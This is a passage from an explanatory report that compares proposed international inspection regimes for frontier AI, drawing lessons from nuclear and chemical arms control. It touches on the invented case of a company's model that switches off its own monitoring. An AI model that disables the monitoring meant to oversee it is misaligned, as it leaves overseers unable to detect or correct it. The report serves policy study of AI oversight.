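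In practice, the designs differ most in whether inspectors can read a developer's internal records. Much of the thinking behind them concerns chips, which are easier to count and harder to hide than test results. But a company can declare every chip correctly and still leave out the test results that matter most. The inspectors proposed by AI Frontiers would have a good chance of finding those results, as would a national regulator with strong legal powers. The treaty organisation might find them too if negotiators gave its inspectors the right to see test records.

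The designs that give inspectors the quickest access also share the findings with the fewest countries. In the US–China arrangement, other countries depend on those two governments to learn what inspectors found, and with national testing even the rival great power might not be told. The treaty organisation could inform all its members at once, but its inspectors would take longer to gain access.

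None of the international designs can stop the model on Monday. The cap on training comes closest. Its technical staff can order a facility to switch off its chips if they can't rule out forbidden work, but the accused government can veto that order. Inspectors inside the company could see the model running but would have no authority to stop it. The treaty organisation and the phased agency have no emergency procedure.

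### Why a great power might cooperate

All five designs depend on the accused great power to admit inspectors, accept their findings or stop the model. Researchers disagree about whether it would have reason to cooperate. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that developers' work can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects AI arms control altogether and stresses how much AI could add to a state's power.

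Daley explains that much of this dispute depends on how long a lead in AI would last. Nobody can yet show how long that would be. A country that expects its rival to catch up soon gains from being warned about the rival's progress, but one that expects a lead to become permanent has little reason to let inspectors slow it down or alert the other side.

The government in the invented case also has more reason to cooperate than most governments that cheat on arms control. Unlike Bashar al-Assad's government, which knew about its own sarin, it may not know that its leading company's model switches off monitoring, and its own country would probably be the first to suffer if the model got out of control. It might still deny the inspectors' finding in public, but it would have good reason to act on it in private.

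### The argument for starting small

Belfield's main evidence for building up an agency gradually is the history of the IAEA. In its early years the agency's safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its members agreed on the standard inspection agreement about thirteen years after its founding. A small AI body could likewise train inspectors and find out which tests work before governments trusted it with more. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think it is too soon to say whether it is most feasible to stop the spread of AI, verify limits on it or give one international body a monopoly, but they find that some measures would be worthwhile in all three cases.

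Technical work can also begin before politicians agree on anything. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI research. Scher and colleagues propose the most demanding final treaty of the five designs, but they suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with a joint declaration and limited exchanges of information.

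The IAEA's inspection system took a long time to develop. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes monitoring AI harder, because chips spread and training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in three years 16 chips will be able to do what takes 432 today. An AI inspectorate that followed the IAEA's timetable would still be negotiating its basic inspection rules long after small clusters had become dangerous.

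Small agreements don't always grow, either. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the American government wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. States signed a complete ban 33 years later, but it is still not in force.

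### When a weak body does harm

A weak inspectorate can also make other governments less careful. Let *h* be the chance that a developer is hiding a violation and *d* the chance that inspectors would discover it if so. If they report nothing wrong, and they never raise false alarms, the chance that the developer is hiding something is still

$$\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d) + (1-h)}.$$

Suppose *h* is 20%. If inspectors only read declarations and would discover one hidden violation in ten, a clean report lowers the chance of a violation to about 18%. If they would discover nine in ten, a clean report lowers it to about 2%. The danger is that governments will treat the first report like the second and cut back their own intelligence work.

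In the invented case, an agency that only collected declarations would have recorded that the model passed 40 tests. If it had then listed the developer as compliant, it would have vouched for a cheater, as the IAEA did in Iraq. The engineer would then have found it harder to persuade anyone that something was wrong.

An inspectorate can reduce this risk by publishing what it did not check, as the OPCW did with Syria's declaration. It can also limit the number of companies it inspects at first, instead of limiting its powers. The IAEA began with few plants but could send inspectors into them, while the Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons without giving anyone the right to inspect. Starting with two developers that give inspectors access to their records and internal models would be better than starting with 50 countries that only submit forms.
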